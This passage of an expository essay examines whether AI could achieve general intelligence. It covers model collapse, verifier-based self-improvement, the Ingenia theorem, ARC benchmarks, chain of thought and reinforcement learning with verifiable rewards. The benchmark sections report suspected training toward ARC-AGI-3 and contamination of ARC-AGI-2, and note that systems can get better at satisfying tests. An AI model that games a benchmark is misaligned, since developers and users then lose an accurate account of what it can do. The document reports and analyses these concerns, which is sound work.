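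They also used a simple linear model to explain why. If data are replaced, each generation adds one unit of error, so 200 generations add 200 units. If data accumulate, the batch from generation *i* is only about 1/*i* of the total, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units, however long the process runs.

The experiments were small, and their "real" stories had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accumulation also worked less well for images. In models that generated faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. Researchers also disagree on how much synthetic data is safe. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly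 sensitive to even minimal amounts, while *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding fresh real data at each round prevents it.

An intelligence explosion requires models to improve on their predecessors as well as avoid collapse. Keeping a model's error bounded does not make it better, and nothing in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments gives it a way to improve.

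### Does autonomy close the loop?

An early version of Zenil's paper went further, claiming to prove that collapse is inevitable if αₜ, the share of the training signal that comes from outside at generation *t*, falls toward zero. It therefore concluded that current training methods are incompatible with the usual stories of an intelligence explosion, in which AI relies less and less on people. A later version, retitled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, drops this claim.

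The corrected mathematics shows what was wrong. If each successor matches its training mixture exactly, each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. Suppose the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. After *T* generations the error is 1/(*T* + 1) of what it was, so it vanishes even though the outside share does too. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. What counts is the total amount of correction over time. (This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which enters afresh in every generation and calls for more correction or larger samples.)

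The early version also treated independence from people as independence from the world. Zenil now separates them, noting that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking outside evidence and might even design better experiments than people do. The two are easy to confuse because "closed" can describe either. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* calls a loop closed when models keep improving themselves and producing further models, whereas Zenil means that no outside information enters the loop. An automated laboratory that runs its own experiments would be closed in the first sense but not the second.

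### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. If it trains on all of them, it learns to go on solving the problem 1 per cent of the time. If a proof checker first throws out the failures, the training target changes. Each answer *y* that passes now has the probability

*Q*(*y* | pass) = *Q*(*y*)/*p*,

where *p* is the pass rate, and every failure has probability zero. With *p* at 1 per cent, each correct answer becomes 100 times as likely. The model wrote every word of this training data, but it could not reliably tell which attempts were right, and the checker could. That is why reinforcement learning with a verifier is not a closed loop.

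Real training gets only part of the way to this target, and it is of little use unless what the model learns carries over to other problems. The model must also solve the problem some of the time at the start, because otherwise the checker has nothing to select and developers have to start with easier problems.

The data processing inequality, a theorem about information, does not rule out this kind of progress, because a model's ability can grow while its information stays the same. The theorem implies that a model cannot gain information about the world by processing what it already has. An experiment can add information because it brings in a measurement, but a proof checker only works out what follows from fixed rules. Such work can still improve ability. In chess, for example, the rules already determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation,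 and programs that know only the rules have become far stronger by playing against themselves. Zenil accepts that ability can grow this way, and argues that a larger search can reach useful explanations that were already implicit in the data.

He also tested closed and open loops directly, using 48 hidden rules that each generate a string of 0s and 1s. A program received the first eight bits of a string. In each of 14 rounds, it then added a bit to its evidence and revised its guess at the rule. In the closed loop, it generated each new bit from its current guess. It found the true rule in only one of the 48 cases and predicted the next 64 bits with 54 per cent accuracy, hardly better than a coin toss. When an outside source instead supplied the true value of a randomly chosen bit, accuracy reached 99 per cent. When the program selected the bit on which its leading candidate rules disagreed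 most, and the source supplied its value, it found all 48 rules. The program's guess agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted in every condition, so agreement did not indicate progress. However, the outside source made the task rather easy by supplying true bits of the string itself, which help much more than the pass or fail result from a test suite.

Real verifiers also make mistakes. In the early version of his paper, Zenil held that self-improvement with a verifier depends on a perfect one, which does not exist in open-ended fields. But an imperfect verifier can help a great deal. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If 1 per cent of a model's programs are correct, about 17 per cent of those that pass will be correct. Running the same tests again would not raise that figure, because the same wrong programs would pass again.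 A second suite with the same error rate but independent mistakes would raise it to about 80 per cent.

The main concern is therefore whether the grader is independent of the model it grades. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model grades itself, and even a separate grader may share some of a model's blind spots if the two were trained similarly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models refining text using their own feedback usually stop improving within a few rounds. Zenil warns that even outside tests can become less useful as a system gets better at satisfying them, and that keeping the tests valid may become harder than producing candidates.

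Today's models don't meet the premise that no outside information enters training, because developers keep human text in the training data and also train on test results and proofs. AI research also has an outside check, since developers can measure whether a training run lowers error on held-out data. Such checks make sustained improvement possible.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

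The later title of Zenil's paper refers to a separate claim, which concerns Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length *L* bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can carry it out exactly, but some researchers have argued that language models approximate it. Zenil replies that the next-token training objective rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data and does not weight programs by length.

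He supports the reply with measurements from a companion study, which compared 26 language models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared. Any mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of 10 per cent cannot fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. Every language model fell further behind than that on its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best by 4.5 bits and the median by 36.5.

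This is evidence against calling the models approximate Solomonoff predictors, at least when they predict digits in the format of the test. It is much weaker evidence against general intelligence, because nobody has shown that people meet the standard. Zenil does not claim that a transformer could never learn such a procedure. He thinks an explosion requires a system that constructs candidate mechanisms, works out their consequences, and tests them against something it does not control. He says that a transformer that wrote executable models, tested them with tools, and revised them after failures would qualify. That would be a language model with added components, so his argument does not call for a new framework.

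### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), make a more sweeping claim. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy. Their result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, concerns a learner that receives examples of situations and of what people do in them. The learner must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

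Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours appropriate in *s*. The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is appropriate. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, and it can shrink, though not too quickly, as the length *n* of the situation's description grows. The program therefore has to do only slightly better than chance, but according to the theorem, no efficient method can find such a program. If even a program this weak is out of reach, human-level AI would seem hopeless.

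The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to this problem would also solve one that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, someone receives example inputs with yes-or-no labels and must tell whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. They are promised that one of the two is true. An efficient learner of the kind van Rooij and colleagues describe would make this easy, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the program it produces beats chance on fresh ones. No efficient method for the hard problem is thought to exist, so no such learner should exist either.

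*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the hard problem allows examples from any distribution, including ones designed to look like noise, whereas human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and natural images have regularities at every scale. A learner could do well on human behaviour and fail on the hard problem, in which case the reduction fails. If the theorem is instead about learners that must cope with every distribution, it is sound, but it shows only that some functions cannot be learned, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

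Guerzhoy tests this diagnosis by replacing human-like behaviour in the proof with recognising the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012.

A defender of the proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes functions hard enough for the proof to work. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since working memory is small. People use pen and paper, but if the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, as when a chain of thought helps a transformer with a long calculation. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key and the data omit the key, no learner could predict the result, so failing to predict it is little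 evidence about intelligence. When people follow known algorithms, the data may well include code for them.

Any repaired proof would also have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the fact that every network design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, suit images. No design is best for every possible problem, but a design only has to suit the problems that actually occur. The report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij includes this qualification: the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. The theorem gives no reason to think that a design suited to general intelligence can't be found, though perhaps nobody will ever find one.

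Even if the theorem were sound, it would do little to support the view that AI needs a new framework. It is not specific to transformers or next-token prediction, so it would apply equally to LeCun's architecture and any other system that had to learn human-like behaviour from examples. It would also leave open whether a machine could become good at AI research without behaving like a person. Sceptics who want to show that the current framework in particular must fall short have to rely instead on how language models perform on problems unlike those they trained on.

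## Do language models generalise beyond their training data?

A model generalises when it succeeds on cases that were not in its training data. Getting 32 + 46 right after seeing 31 + 46 requires only a little generalisation, while working out the rules of an unfamiliar game requires much more. It is hard for outsiders to tell how far a language model generalises, because developers train on much of the public web and seldom publish a full list of what they used.

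### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

The most regular findings concern new text of a familiar kind. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error on text it had not seen falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model, the dataset or the amount of computation. When data and computation are plentiful, the curve for a model with *N* weights is roughly

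*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶,

where *L* is the average prediction error and *N*c is a constant. Doubling the number of weights lowers the error by about 5 per cent, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 16 per cent. These scaling laws let a laboratory estimate a large model's error before paying to train it, but they don't tell it which tasks the model will be able to do.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) looked at performance on individual tasks instead of average error. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion weights, when accuracy rose sharply. If abilities can appear without warning, general intelligence might too.

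Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and it earns credit only if all ten are right. Its success rate is *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.50, that is only 0.1 per cent, which looks like zero on a small test. As *p* rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate rises from about 11 to 60 per cent.

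When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps in performance between smaller and larger models became gradual improvements. On larger tests, small models that had seemed incapable of the arithmetic did better than chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

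This undermines the idea that a new ability appears suddenly at a certain size, but the improvement is still real for someone who needs all ten steps done. As in LeCun's compounding-error formula, a small gain in reliability at each step matters more the longer the task is. A laboratory that gives research tasks to a model needs the whole task finished, so such gains could speed up its work abruptly.

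Some jumps in performance may also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Even where the curve is smooth, it does not show whether a model gets its steps right by recalling similar text or by working them out.

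### Learned procedures

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this can involve real calculation by training transformers on lists of inputs and outputs. A different hidden linear rule connected the inputs to the outputs in each list, so the network could not have stored the answers. Given a new list, it predicted the next output about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such a rule.

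In ordinary language models, however, some of what looks like learning from examples is only recognition of a familiar task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models example questions with randomly chosen answers, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell. The models had apparently used the examples to identify the kind of task, then relied on what they had learned in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, later reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews, say, were marked negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large ones could follow it.

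The clearest evidence that training can produce a procedure comes from tiny networks. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described networks that fitted their training examples perfectly but did badly on all others. After much more training on the same examples, the networks suddenly did well on the others too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock with 113 hours. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. From its weights, the researchers found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle, combined the angles for *a* and *b* using trigonometric identities, and scored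 each candidate answer *c* by

cos( 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113 ).

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct answer. For any single value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network added the scores for several values of *k*. These scores all peak together only at the correct answer.

Nobody programmed this method. The network first memorised its examples, and the procedure then developed gradually in the weights while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. So here too, a gradual change in the weights led to a sudden rise in accuracy. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured the procedure because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table does.

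Grokking shows that networks trained on examples can do more than memorise them. But this network had one layer and was trained on one task, using nearly a third of all possible questions. A large language model may have learned a procedure for one kind of problem but only memorised fragments for another.

### Altered problems

One way to tell generalisation from memorisation is to change a familiar problem in ways that should make no difference. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from a widely used test into templates, then produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

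Scores also varied between sets of questions, by more than 12 percentage points for some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but luck could explain much of it. Over 50 sets of 100 questions, a solver with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would typically score about 13 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

The models had more trouble with irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and even OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, who may also assume that a detail in a school problem is there for a reason,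 but a reliable procedure for counting kiwis would not subtract the small ones.

The best models were already scoring near the maximum on school arithmetic in 2024, so such tests reveal little about the models of 2026. Models still show a weakness on harder tests of the same kind. The AI developer Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making its first move. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A 2026 model can therefore understand a type of puzzle very well and still lose its advantage over an older model when the rules are combined in a less familiar way.

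### Chollet's definition and the first ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or by building in the answer. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, the definition is an average over many tasks of

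(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience).

By this measure, a system that needs ten million games to play as well as a person who has played fifty is much less intelligent than the person. The full formula depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general, so Chollet also created a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

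Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in enclosed shapes or extending a line until it hits an obstacle. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so wide reading shouldn't help much.

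For years, scaling up language models barely raised their scores on this format. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules or made them depend on context, and leading models at first scored in the low single digits. The Decoder reports that by July 2026 Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second.

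An annual competition tests smaller systems under tight limits on computation. ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the best 2025 entry solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that entry made heavy use of synthetic puzzles and built on test-time training, in which the system briefly trains on a new puzzle's own examples before answering. Its weights therefore do change in use.

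In December 2026 four teams scored above 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent with open-source AI and no internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. These results weaken ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of general intelligence. If a model that small, with no general training, can solve a third of the puzzles, a high score does not require broad ability.

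### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, though this does not mean that every person could solve every game.

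Scores depend on how many actions the player uses. For a completed level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1 per cent. Reasoning between actions is free. The test therefore measures how much experience of the game a model needs, and leaves out both the computation it uses and everything it learned in training.

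When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best reported score was 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the same harness with 81.2 per cent, Faisal reports.

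Most of the rise in scores seems to come from models working out more games, and less of it from wasting fewer moves. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to fail to grasp a game or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people. The scoring formula probably does not explain the whole rise, though squaring the ratio could make gradual progress look sudden, much as the ten-step task does. A model that completed every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would score 63 per cent, while one that needed five times the baseline would score 4 per cent.

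The Decoder reported at launch that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize now uses the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves. This result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would continue to use actions more efficiently than AI.

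### Scaffolding and spending

Astra's best score, 99.9 per cent, came from that second set-up, the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Several models do far better this way:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
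|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Gemini and GPT-6.2 are Faisal's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in the company's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with the two settings enabled. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

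A sceptic can conclude that the result is due to the adapter software rather than the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. That objection is somewhat weaker now that Google's Gemini shows a similar gain with its own adapter.

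It matters more whether the added software contains any knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, provided that developers report them and their cost. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University that shows why. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, because the designers, rather than the model, had done the generalising.

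Preserved reasoning, by contrast, gives the model no hints about the game. People would also play badly if they forgot their thoughts after each move and had only their notes. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which won a prize for its open-source entry, found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness reflects a real improvement between the two OpenAI models, because both had the same memory restriction. The set-up accounts for much of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

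Spending explains less than one might expect, since Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817 and its best run without it cost $26,098. People were still at least ten times as cost-efficient. Even divided among all 135 environments, which is more than the test set contains, $18,817 comes to about $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Targeted training or general adaptation

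Developers may have trained their models for this kind of game. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic could have had people label good play on similar puzzles, or used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and the discovery of rules, without seeing the test games. On Witness, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning says this pattern fits training on genre-specific data, but his test cannot identify what Anthropic used.

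This concern has precedents. When the foundation's staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about six months.

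Those who think language models can adapt generally can point to how Astra played. ARC Prize describes it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. In one game it invented a shorthand for its plans, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record the order in which it would move two mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others for combat and for moving guards. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. Memorised solutions would not explain this behaviour. It also answers some of the doubts about world models and symbols, because Astra built a working model of a small world and used symbols to reason about it.

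A model can be trained on many similar games and still have to work out a new one. Training most likely made the models very good at learning new games of a broadly familiar kind, but Witness suggests that this ability declines as games become less familiar. Outsiders cannot tell how steeply it declines, because developers have not disclosed how many similar games they used. Chollet's formula counts training on similar games as experience, so Astra's efficiency within a game is not enough to determine how intelligent it is by his definition.

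Once trained, Astra learned these games in fewer actions than the typical person. This qualifies Sutskever's complaint that models generalise far worse than people, and it supports Amodei's view that the fair comparison with a human learner is a finished model. But Astra had to be trained to that point first. If each new kind of problem requires months of targeted training, people still have to notice what models can't do and build the practice tasks. AI companies have strong reasons to do that for AI research, since they know the work well and would be the first to benefit.

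### What ARC Prize now says

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement published by OpenAI. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that beating the test would not prove AGI. It does regard Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation, and says that Astra built causal models of unfamiliar environments and reached goals without instructions, as the test intended.

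The foundation's reservation is that the games are small, have fixed goals, and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Training runs are noisier, and a researcher often has to decide what would count as success. The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones.

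## Is chain-of-thought reasoning a step toward general intelligence?

Scores on the first ARC puzzles jumped when OpenAI trained a model to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and leading models now routinely do this. Writing out steps lets a transformer do calculations it otherwise could not. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to use the steps well, but mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. Chain of thought would be a large step toward general intelligence if this skill carried over to problems that a program can't check.

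### What the written steps add

A transformer uses the same number of layers to predict every token, whether it is the last digit of a long calculation or the word "the". Within each layer, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, which is fast but doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before. With a chain of thought, the model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. The text thus provides extra sequential steps and also serves as scratch memory.

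Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a task like the shell game. Each input was a list of shuffles of five items, and the network had to work out their combined effect. The networks solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Each written step gave the arrangement so far, so the network only had to apply one more shuffle to get the next.

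The chain helped by giving the networks extra computation, not just more information to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training other networks to predict the same partial results without letting them read those results back, and these networks did far worse. The content of the steps matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than when it answered at once.

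In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. They studied log-precision transformers, which store each internal number in just enough bits to keep track of positions in the text. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
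|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| In proportion to *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including the shell game |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A circuit for a TC⁰ problem has a fixed number of layers however long the input is, though it can grow wider. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the current symbol at a place on the tape, it looks back for the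 latest token that records a write there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that with no limit on chain length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

Fixed depth is therefore a poor candidate for the missing capacity X, because a model that writes out its steps isn't confined to that depth. But the theorem does not bring general intelligence much closer. A laptop can also solve problems in P if given the right program. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. In the shell-game experiment, the researchers supplied the correct steps. The results also assume a slightly modified transformer. The claim that a network without intermediate steps must fail on long enough lists of shuffles depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture.

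### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers can be checked. It needs correct answers but not correct steps. The model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight or sixteen. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely.

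In a common version, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound argument. If all eight fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

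Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives the base model (the model before this training) new abilities or brings out those it already had. Since the model learns only from answers it already sometimes produces, RLVR may just make it better at finding them.

### Does the training create ability or surface it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained ones by giving both many attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then on average

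pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model succeeds, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but the average chance of solving it at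 least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100 per cent to 50.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. In a smaller comparison, the base model would also readily have written the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not create new ways of reasoning, but they left open whether much longer training would change this. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) beat its base at every number of attempts.

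In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer, running more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with measures to keep its answers varied. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, pass@*k* at high *k* still fell.

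Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how this could happen. If a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. They tested the idea in four invented algebraic systems that no model could have seen in its training data. After training on single operations only, the models could solve some problems of two to five operations that they had previously failed. Success on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps. A model that never solves a hard problem can therefore still learn from easier ones, though training also made the models worse at some problems.

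Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how often a model must solve a problem before we say it can. A model that succeeds 0.24 per cent of the time, or about once in 400 attempts, will fail 128 attempts in a row about 73 per cent of the time, so it would usually appear unable to solve the problem in a test of that size. No number of failures can prove that a base model could never have succeeded.

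Later work suggests that pass@256 is a misleading measure of what training adds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100 per cent. More training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which can lower its score on other problems. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

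Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. Some of the gains may be luck, since a model that succeeds on average once in 300 attempts has a 43 per cent chance of failing 256 in a row. In a second, more persuasive experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a version of RLVR that penalises failures even when there is no success to compare them with. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

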